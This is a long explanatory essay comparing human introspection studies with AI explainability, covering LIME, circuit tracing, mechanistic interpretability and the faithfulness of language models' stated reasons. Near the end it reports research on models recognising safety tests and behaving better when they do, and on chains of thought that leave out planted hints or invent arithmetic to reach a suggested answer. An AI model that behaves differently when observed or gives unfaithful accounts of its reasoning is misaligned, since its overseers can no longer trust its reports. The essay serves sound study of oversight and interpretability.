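Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering what happened in their minds. On this account, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. He uses private knowledge only to check quickly that his worst enemies were not among the guests.

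Under this theory, people explain themselves correctly whenever the real cause is also the plausible one, and an outsider will then be right just as often. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Five facts varied: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated her on four qualities and said how much each of the five facts had affected each rating. Other women, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgment.

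Nisbett and Bellows compared these reports with the actual effects using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one rises as the other falls. For ratings of intelligence, the correlation was 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the outsiders. Both groups could draw on the common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so their reports were no use as a guide to the actual effects. The outsiders made much the same errors.

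The comparison has a weakness because it averaged over all the readers. Suppose the spilled coffee put half of them off and charmed the other half. The average effect would be close to zero, and a researcher would conclude that none of the readers knew how the coffee had affected them, although all of them might have been right. A test of self-knowledge has to compare each person's report with that person's own choices.

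In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers extends the idea from the causes of behaviour to thoughts themselves. He holds that people learn what they think the same way they learn what others think, by interpreting evidence. The main difference is that they have more evidence about themselves, including their inner speech and mental images. If Carruthers is right, the officer who refused Li Wei knows more about his own thinking than his colleagues do, but he knows it in the same indirect way.

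In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that people are good at producing explanations but poor at checking them because human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, where it helps people justify themselves, persuade others, and judge whether to be persuaded. This would explain why people look for arguments that support their own side and are easily satisfied with them. It would also explain why only about one person in ten solves a well-known card puzzle alone, while most small groups solve it once their members start to argue. Hall and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, as participants using their skill in argument to persuade themselves.

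In 2016, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier asked participants to solve simple reasoning problems and write down arguments for their answers. The researchers later showed them what they said were other people's answers and arguments, one of which was really the participant's own. More than half of those who did not recognise their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when the argument was bad.

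Mercier and Sperber's theory holds that people produce reasons mainly to convince others, which helps explain why an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. This does not mean that the reasons are usually false. An officer who knows he must defend a refusal to his manager may look for a defensible reason before he decides, and refuse only if he finds one. His stated reason then helped produce the decision. The theory also supports giving reasons to people who can object to them, as in an appeal, since other people are better at finding flaws in a person's reasons than that person is.

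### What the experimenters asked, and when

Much of the criticism of these experiments concerns the questions researchers asked. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, or have just attended to, because it is still in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem gives useful evidence about how she solves it, and the talking does not change her method much. Reports become unreliable when researchers ask about something the person never noticed, ask long afterwards, or ask *why*, because she then has to infer the answer. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were of this kind.

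On this view, a bank would learn more about its officers if they thought aloud while reading applications than if they wrote down their reasons at the end of the week. A recording might show that the officer paused at Li Wei's spelling, but it would not show that the clouds made any difference unless he thought about them.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four conditions for any test that claims to show that people are unaware of an influence:

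- Nothing irrelevant, such as a wish to look sensible, should affect the person's answers.
- The questions should ask about the information that actually guided the choice.
- The researchers should ask during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards.
- The person should have the same cues when answering as when choosing.

Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails the second condition. Shoppers tend to examine a row of goods from left to right, and they may compare each item with the one before and prefer the later one if it seems no worse. With four identical pairs, a shopper who follows this rule always chooses the last. If she says she chose for quality, she is then telling the truth, because she was comparing quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day of the week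 had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

This is a good defence of the shopper's sincerity, and it may apply to the loan officer too. Perhaps the overcast sky made him gloomier, the gloom made a score of 584 look worse, and he refused the loan because the score looked bad. His explanation would then describe the last step correctly but leave out what made the difference. The shopper's explanation would have the same gap, since she would probably have passed over the same pair of stockings if it had been on the left, though she would have denied it.

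Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences play a large part in decisions. They also point to studies from the 1980s in which people explained their own choices better than observers could, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's prediction.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, asked whether people could do better with help. They repeated the experiment with the faces, using the same photographs as one of Johansson's follow-up studies. Each participant again made 15 choices, with three swaps. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons, as in the original experiment, and got similar results. After the other swap, the experimenter returned the photograph face down and interviewed the participant before they could look at it. With this help, participants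 noticed the swap in 80 per cent of cases.

The interviewer brings the person back to the moment of choice by asking what he was seeing, hearing and feeling. She does not ask why he made the choice, and she steers him away from general remarks and justifications. She waits for signs that he is reliving the moment, such as slower speech or eyes that drift away from hers, before she asks how he went about choosing.

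The interview clearly helped people remember which face they had chosen, but the experiment did not test whether the reasons they recalled were the real ones. The procedure also gave them time to memorize the original face before they saw the false one, so some of the improvement may have come from the delay and the hidden photograph rather than from better access to their own minds. Even so, the result suggests that people who miss the swap often have a usable memory of their choice but do not consult it.

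### Homes, films and a hundred choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of how well individuals know their own reasons. Its five studies included 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed. In two studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent. In another, they chose between real films, knowing that they would have to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Each person made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They had to wait at least seven seconds before each choice. Participants knew that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

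Afterwards they said how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers worked out from the 100 choices how much each attribute had really counted, and compared the two. For people who weigh everything up, the calculation treats the value of an option, *V*, as the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight. The chance of choosing option A over option B is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

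where β describes how consistently the person picks the option she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she almost never picks the worse one.

Suppose Ana has to choose between home A, which scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B, which scores 0.5 and 0.8. If her weights are 0.8 for size and 0.2 for the kitchen, A is worth 0.76 to her and B 0.56. With β at 10, she will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. If her weights are 0.3 and 0.7 instead, A is worth 0.41 and B 0.71, and she will choose A about 5 per cent of the time. A single choice of A is therefore nearly 19 times as probable under the first pair of weights as under the second. After 100 choices, a computer can find the weights that best fit her behaviour.

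The simplified example below has only four attributes. The first row shows the weights that fit Ana's choices, the second the weights she reported, and the third the weights guessed by an observer who watched her choose.

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet street | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to her choices | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ana's report | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Observer's guess | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

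The average of every row is 0.4, and the correlation depends on how far each weight is above or below it. The fitted weights differ from the average by 0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2, and Ana's reported weights by 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the results gives 0.16. The squares of the fitted differences add up to 0.24 and the squares of the reported ones to 0.16. The correlation is therefore

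0.16 / √(0.24 × 0.16) ≈ 0.82

The same calculation for the observer gives about 0.41. By this measure, Ana knows herself twice as well as the observer does, but she still thinks the kitchen counted as much as size, when size counted twice as much.

Ana's result is close to the real average. The average correlation between fitted and reported weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The results also hardly changed when the researchers counted only attributes that people said they had used, so people weren't scoring well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored.

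Nisbett and Wilson held that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's, and the observers made that comparison possible. Morris and colleagues had each observer watch all 100 choices of one person and click on the same options, and paid observers more for a more accurate account of how that person had chosen. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus, but their accounts were still more accurate. Their correlations were on average 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films.

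Ana might have beaten the observer without looking inward, simply by knowing that she has always hated small rooms. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers similar in age and background to the person they watched guessed no better than other observers. The researchers accept that this does not settle the matter. They suggest an experiment that would alter people's choices in a way nobody could foresee, such as with a subtle visual cue, and then ask those people whether they noticed the change.

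People were much less accurate about their method than about their weights. Only 40 per cent chose as the formula assumes, by weighing every attribute and combining the results. The rest took short cuts. Some relied on one attribute, some gave equal weight to everything they cared about, and some noted only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. These short cuts combine to make six possible methods. In the studies of homes, 35 and 36 per cent of people correctly identified their whole method, and in the study of films 47 per cent did. Guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time.

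Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their prediction for the methods, 36 per cent, was accurate, but they were far too pessimistic about the weights. Their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The low opinion of self-knowledge that supports the equal-opacity argument is common among experts, but it underestimates people's self-knowledge for decisions like these.

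A few features of the study probably make people look more accurate than they are. The researchers excluded about a fifth of those who made choices, mostly for inattention or confusion. The choices were easy, and the table showed every consideration. The weights also describe a person's general policy over 100 choices, while Li Wei wants an explanation of just one. On the other hand, any error in fitting the weights would make people look less accurate.

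People also varied widely around these averages. Some reported their weights almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. The researchers could not predict who would do well from tests of reasoning and attention, experience, or people's own ratings of how well they understand themselves.

### What the loan officer can know

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked about different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked people about attributes they had read in a table and knew to be relevant. Nisbett and Wilson asked about the order in which goods were laid out, or words from an earlier task, which people wouldn't think of as reasons. People are fairly good at saying how much they cared about the things they were considering, but bad at noticing other influences.

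A loan officer looks at an applicant's credit score, income and debts, and his bank has taught him how much each should count. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report with some accuracy how much weight they gave each factor, and thought this was because of their training. If the loan officer says that he relies heavily on credit scores, he is probably right. He may be less sure whether he adds the factors up or rejects any applicant with a score below 600.

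Weather seems to have a small effect on loan decisions. Going by a study of American lenders, the difference between a perfectly sunny day and an overcast one would decide only 16 or 17 applications in every thousand. A loan officer explaining a refusal will almost certainly not mention it, and the loan file makes it unusually easy to give a false reason because it nearly always contains a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to misidentify the causes of their behavior when plausible causes that had no influence were readily available, and to give more stereotyped explanations as time passed. Both conditions apply to an officer who dictates a refusal letter a week later with the applicant's score of 584 in front of him.

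Li Wei's grammar falls between the two. It is in the file and the officer knows he has seen it, so he could probably notice its influence if he tried, but he may not want to. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to judgements about people, where someone may prefer not to know about his own prejudices, or may know about them and not say so.

People are opaque in the sense that nobody can fully explain a decision, but their reasons are not mostly invented. They can usually name the main factors in familiar decisions with explicit criteria, though not every influence or the exact method they used. Their explanations may be little better than a stranger's guess when they involve matters of taste, influences outside the task, or choices they have half forgotten. Whether AI systems are equally opaque depends on how they do on the same kind of test. Researchers have begun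 to test language models this way, comparing the weight a model's explanation gives each factor with the weight estimated from its decisions.

The experiments also weaken Hill's reply that human opacity is at least familiar. People may know roughly what others are likely to do, but they are poor judges of how well anyone can explain it. Most of the participants who missed every swapped photograph were sure they would have noticed a swap, and the decision scientists made the opposite mistake. An applicant is no better able to judge, because the tone of an explanation did not reveal whether it was made up, and nothing Morris and colleagues measured predicted whose explanations were reliable. To find out whether her officer explains his decisions accurately, Li Wei needs someone to compare his reasons with his decisions, as she would for a machine.

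## Whether a full explanation of an advanced AI system is possible

The loan officer could probably name his main reasons for refusing Li Wei, but not everything that influenced him. Critics of explanation think an advanced AI system is in the same position, because nobody can identify every factor and step behind its decisions. That is true of Gemma today, and some writers argue that it will always be true of the most capable systems, however good the tools for explaining them become.

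### Summaries that are accurate in one place

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that a simpler model built to imitate an opaque one can't fully explain it. A perfect imitation would be the same as the original model, so any simpler version must differ from it somewhere. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it misrepresents the original for about one person in ten, and someone reading an explanation of her own case can't tell whether she is one of them.

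A very small model shows how this happens. Suppose it takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and multiplies them:

f(*x*, *y*) = *x* × *y*

A tool such as LIME does not look at this rule. It fits a straight-line formula to nearby inputs, with one fixed weight for *x* and another for *y*. Near *x* = 3 and *y* = 0.1, that formula is

f ≈ 0.1*x* + 3*y* − 0.3

Near *x* = 3 and *y* = 0.1, raising *y* by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the result, while raising *x* by 0.1 adds only 0.01, so the tool identifies *y* as the factor that matters. Near *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 3, the weights swap, so the tool identifies *x* instead. The model computes 0.3 in both cases by the same rule.

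Each summary is accurate near its own case. At *x* = 3.1 and *y* = 0.2, the formula above gives 0.61, close to the true answer of 0.62. But at *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 3, it gives 8.71 instead of 0.3. If *x* and *y* were facts about loan applicants, one applicant would correctly be told that *y* mattered most in her case, and another that *x* did. Neither could use her own explanation to predict how the lender would treat the other.

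A model that imitates another system can also predict its decisions correctly while using the wrong factors. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

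Some models can still be fully explained. "It multiplies the two numbers" is a full explanation of f because it is equivalent to the model, as Rudin requires, and simple enough for a child to follow. A full explanation is impossible only when a model has no description short enough for a person to understand, and Rudin advises against using such models when much is at stake. She reports that COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, predicts new arrests no better than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. She thinks simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data are meaningful facts in a table, and she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

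A credit file is a table of this kind, so the simplest solution to Li Wei's problem would be for a bank to score her with a formula that anybody can read. This would not help with systems that people buy to read letters, write software or hold a conversation. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), there are no signs that methods for building readable models will become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

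### Explanations that lose detail

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanations to leave out more as models grow. He describes explanation as a kind of compression. People can take in only so much, so an explanation stays about the same length while the model gets bigger. A notice with two reasons leaves out eight of the ten weights in a small scoring formula. For Gemma, it leaves out nearly all of the 12 billion weights, which would take about 380 years to read at one number a second.

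Reading the weights would not reveal the training data that shaped them either. Sarkar calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He compares explaining a model without its training data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

This argument assumes that a model's size measures how much there is to explain. Li Wei's refusal might have depended on only two facts, no matter how many weights the model used to compute it. Sarkar himself mentions the hypothesis that a large network usually contains a much smaller one that could learn to perform as well on its own.

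In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove that the loss of detail is unavoidable. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that decides on a mortgage from 100 facts about the applicant. If it reports every fact and weight, the explanation is useless. If it reports only the top two facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the decision might have been different without the other 98.

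Yampolskiy's proof treats an explanation as a shorter description of the model and its input that loses no relevant information. There are eight strings of three binary digits, such as 010, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter code. The same is true for strings of any length. He infers that some decisions cannot have an accurate description shorter than the whole model.

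The counting argument is correct, but it shows only that some strings cannot be compressed, not that any real decision is among them. Such strings look random, whereas a lender's model is useful because its decisions follow patterns, which a shorter description can capture. Yampolskiy also requires complete accuracy, and his main subject is a superintelligent system acting in new and unrestricted situations. He accepts that people can explain and understand a program that plays noughts and crosses. Gemma lies somewhere between these two systems, and the proof does not establish where.

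Yampolskiy's second claim, "incomprehensibility", is that no human could understand some completely accurate explanations. A chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A much more capable system might have a justification too long or difficult for anyone to follow, and would have to simplify it, as parents do when a five-year-old asks where babies come from. He warns that such a system could also tailor a false explanation to its listener.

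This is plausible for systems far more intelligent than people, but it assumes that one person has to understand everything. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet a group can divide the work and investigate why one crashed. In the chess example, the 12 moves give a normative reason for the sacrifice, not an account of how the program chose it. They would justify the sacrifice even if the program had found it by luck.

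Yampolskiy thinks his result applies to every sufficiently complex intelligence, including people. If he is right, neither the officer nor Gemma can give a full explanation. That helps the equal-opacity argument only against those who demand a full explanation.

### Explanations that run out of time

Even if an engineer understood a model completely, she would still have to explain it to someone else. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, want it to succeed and share some knowledge.

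They picture what a person knows as a network of linked concepts. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept that the listener already has and build a path from there. An engineer might start explaining a diagnostic program to a doctor with the mathematics of training, when she should have started with the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions. The shared concept exists, but she has to find it, and each attempt takes time. If she knows *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, the average number of attempts is

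*N* / (*K* + 1)

An explainer who knows 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with her listener needs about 27 attempts to find a shared one. An expert who knows 3,000 concepts and still shares only 10 needs about 273, so greater expertise makes explaining harder unless the number of shared concepts grows too.

The listener may sensibly give up before then. If she has no idea how many concepts they share, the first attempt has a one in two chance of working. Each failure suggests that they share fewer than she hoped, so the chance falls to one in three after one failure and one in seven after five. If she values a successful explanation at 100 and the effort of each attempt at 15, she should stop after the fifth failure, even though the next attempt might work.

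Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because explanation has failed, and they advise developers to build verified track records in particular fields. They consider trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts an answer on trust cannot adapt it or explain it to others. They also worry that fluent but spurious explanations will lead people to stop asking for real ones.

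Some of their assumptions make explanation easier. For example, the listener accepts any path that starts from something she knows, however long it is. But they also assume that the explainer tries concepts blindly and learns nothing from a failure about what to try next. In practice, a listener says which word she did not understand, and a good teacher changes course. Their result is mostly about how long an explanation takes, and the time available depends on who is asking. Li Wei may have ten minutes on the telephone, but a regulator may have a year.

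### Partial explanations

These writers show that explanations have limits, but not that a partial explanation must be false or useless. Sarkar points out that physicists use equations that ignore water's molecules to predict how it flows. An employee who says he was late because his bus was cancelled has explained his lateness without describing his psychology. If Li Wei learned that better grammar would have got her the loan, she would know something true and important, even though the explanation would leave out the model's 12 billion weights.

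Researchers can also read every weight in Gemma, change any of them, and run the same application again to see what happens, which nobody can do with the officer. Sarkar doubts that this access is much of an advantage, because the raw numbers are not an explanation until somebody summarises them. He compares the problem to three bodies moving under gravity, where physicists know the laws exactly but have no general formula for the result. Whether access leads to understanding is a practical question, and circuit tracing is the best-known attempt to answer it for a language model.

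### Tracing one answer through a language model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). One example is the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

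A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable network to stand in for the model's layers of neurons. This substitute has up to 30 million units, called features, of which only a few hundred are active for any one token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas, and the researchers label each one by reading the passages that activate it. The substitute is a rough copy. In a test on a small model, with the easiest cases excluded, its top prediction for the next token matched the original's only half the time.

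The researchers then adjust the substitute to the one sentence they want to explain. They add a correction wherever its numbers differ from the original's, and they copy the original's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. The adjusted substitute gives exactly the same answer as the model for that sentence. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, a local summary like the straight-line formula for *x* × *y*, which is exact at one point and becomes less reliable further from it.

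Next, the researchers draw a graph of how features influence one another. In the adjusted substitute, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they can draw each contribution as an arrow labelled with its size. A short sentence can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least important features, about nine in ten, which loses roughly a fifth of the explained behaviour, and the researchers group the rest by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas step.

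The graph describes only the substitute model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". These results are evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step and had not simply memorised the sentence.

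This check partly answers Rudin's complaint about COMPAS, since an imitation that used the wrong factors would probably have predicted the wrong results. But the match is only approximate. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after a change, the effect on the substitute was much the same as on the original, but the differences grew in later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the results took a few hours, even for short, simple prompts.

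Ameisen and colleagues describe cases that their method could not fully explain. In one, they asked the model to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. That step depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining. In another case, the model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

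Outsiders can use the method too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version for models whose weights are public, so a researcher could try to trace Li Wei's refusal in Gemma. If it worked, the graph might show features for grammatical errors feeding into the refusal, and suppressing those features might change the refusal to an approval. But the attempt could easily fail, because a loan application is longer than the Dallas sentence and the refusal may depend on which parts of the application the model attends to.

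### What researchers expect now

Circuit tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how the parts of a model produce its behaviour. Researchers' hopes for the field have risen and fallen several times. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they were optimistic after 2023, when they found that combinations of neurons often stood for recognisable concepts. By 2024 and 2025 they were discouraged. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to text unrelated to religion.

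In May 2025, Neel Nanda, a founder of interpretability research who leads Google DeepMind's work on it, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. It responds to arguments like Amodei's that people need to look inside a system because a deceptive one could fake good behaviour. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only reliable way to find deception. He now thinks its supporters apply a double standard, because they reject behavioural tests as unreliable but don't ask whether interpretability is any more reliable.

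Nanda's most important objection is that finding deception in a model is much easier than showing that there is none, because however much of the model researchers understand, the deception might be in the rest. In the discussion below his post, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had covered more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had studied. A reader with experience in neuroscience doubted that easy access to a network's internals would help as much as people expect, arguing that the fundamental difficulties are the same as with brains.

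Nanda recommends keeping interpretability and combining it with other imperfect checks, because a system would find it harder to fool all of them at once. He also acknowledges that advanced AI systems might do research that changes the prospects for interpretability.

In December 2025 his team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, a goal that Google DeepMind said "still feel[s] far out of reach". The team's tools struggled with long chains of thought and with models that act over many steps. Another problem was self-repair, where other parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have disabled, which makes the experiment's result misleading. The team now judges its methods by whether they help with practical tasks.

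The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but partly because the model recognised the tests. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern, and they understood very little else about the model. Google DeepMind cautions that it is hard to be sure such a result is not a side effect of the interference.

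*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) disputes the change of direction, arguing that judging methods by practical results favours whatever beats simpler techniques, whether or not it produces understanding. Anthropic has kept up more of the earlier programme. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports further work on sparse autoencoders, which sort a model's activity into features much as the substitute network does. Google DeepMind had already cut back its work on these autoencoders.

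More recently, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neural networks are much easier to interpret than the field had believed. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job. (A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts the two sides separately.) Some people at OpenAI called this a historic moment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the result important but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability. Researchers who know what each neuron mainly does still have to work out what the neurons do together, just as someone who knows every word in a contract still has to work out what its clauses do together.

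### From one decision to the next

Suppose the tools improve and a bank obtains a perfect trace of its model's decision to refuse Li Wei. The trace shows that the decision depended on her credit score and not on her grammar. Li Wei would have a good answer to her question. But the trace describes only that decision, and someone deciding whether to trust the model wants to know about its future decisions. Grammar might have no effect at a score of 584, where the model would refuse anyway, but determine the outcome for an applicant with a score of 640.

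Lindsey and colleagues call their findings "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say they cannot guarantee that it operates elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found that no single feature was active in all twelve. An explanation of one completion in terms of its features would therefore not have applied to all the others. This does not prove that the model produces the word in twelve different ways, because the method may divide concepts too finely.

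More traces would help, but perhaps less than they seem to. Suppose the bank traced 60 refusals, chosen at random, and found the same acceptable mechanism in all of them. By the rule of three, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 5 per cent of refusals worked differently. But if only a quarter of attempts succeed, the bank would need about 240 attempts to get 60 traces, and the 180 failures might be the cases where the model does something unusual. At three hours an attempt, the work would also take 720 hours.

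People also find it hard to predict one another's decisions from explanations of earlier ones, but they have a partial remedy. A recruiter who gives a reason for a decision is under some pressure to apply it next time, as Peters argued, so her colleagues can learn something about her later decisions from her explanation. A trace does not put a model under this pressure.

An explanation that covers every possible input closes the gap. The three rules about age and past crimes do this, as does "it multiplies the two numbers". Anyone who has read the three rules knows how the model will treat the next person. Ameisen and colleagues came close to this kind of explanation for small sums, where they could check features against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For ordinary language, they found the connections between features mostly too tangled to follow beyond a particular prompt.

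Where no such explanation exists, the best way to generalize from a trace is to derive predictions from it and test them on new cases, as Google DeepMind recommends. Suppose a trace of one refused application suggests that spelling mistakes activated features associated with carelessness, which made refusal more likely. Then other signs of carelessness, such as a blank field or a wrong postcode, should also make refusal more likely, and suppressing those features should raise approvals across hundreds of untraced applications. If both predictions hold, the bank has good evidence of a general mechanism. If they fail, the traced case may have been an exception.

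Explanation and testing are therefore more useful together than alone. The trace suggests tests that an auditor might never have thought of, as the odd asthma result did in the pneumonia study, and the tests show how far the trace applies. The evidence still depends on the bank keeping the same model and on future applicants resembling those in the tests.

It also does not answer Nanda's objection, because successful predictions confirm one mechanism without ruling out another that operates rarely. A lender can tolerate that gap because it can correct a wrong refusal on appeal, but a developer cannot if a single action by its system could cause a catastrophe. For such a system, researchers do not yet have an explanation that covers every case or a way to show that they have missed nothing.

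## Whether AI systems report their own reasons accurately

Gemma always gives an answer within seconds when asked for its reasons, whereas tracing one of its decisions could take an engineer hours and would probably fail. For most people who deal with a language model, its answer is the only explanation they will ever get, so it matters whether that answer describes what produced the decision.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these models cannot accurately report the reasons for their own decisions. When someone asks a model to explain a decision, it predicts more text, just as it did to produce the decision, and the new text is not a report of the earlier calculations. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", a statement that looks like an explanation but comes from outside the process it seems to describe. He gives the example of the New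 York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

His argument holds only if the details of the calculation are unavailable to the model when it writes its reasons, and so cannot shape them. But some of those details are available. A model that explains a decision in the same conversation builds each new word partly from the internal numbers it computed for the earlier ones, including numbers that led to the decision. The model may or may not use those numbers to describe its own reasoning, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

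Sarkar contrasts a model's explanations of its own output, which he calls exoplanations, with the output of tools such as LIME, which he thinks have a real connection to the model's workings. But LIME only imitates a model's outputs, without examining its workings. People use LIME's summaries because they predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and a model's own explanations could pass the same test.

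He also accepts that people rarely mention neurons when they explain themselves, and that their explanations usually serve everyday purposes well enough. Zerilli and colleagues would say this settles the matter, since a judge's reasons do not describe her brain either. Their argument answers the complaint that a model's reasons leave out the mechanism, but people also expect a judge's reasons to be the ones that led to her decision. If a loan officer cites an applicant's credit score but the score did not affect his decision, his explanation is false. Researchers can hold a model's explanations to the same standard.

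### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought has an advantage over reasons given after the answer, because the answer can depend on it. The usual test is to plant an influence in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by reordering the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never said that they had chosen stockings for their place in the row.

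In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added hints to exam questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a note that the answer was 4. The model made up arithmetic that led to 4, and an analysis of its internals showed that those steps had little effect on its answer.

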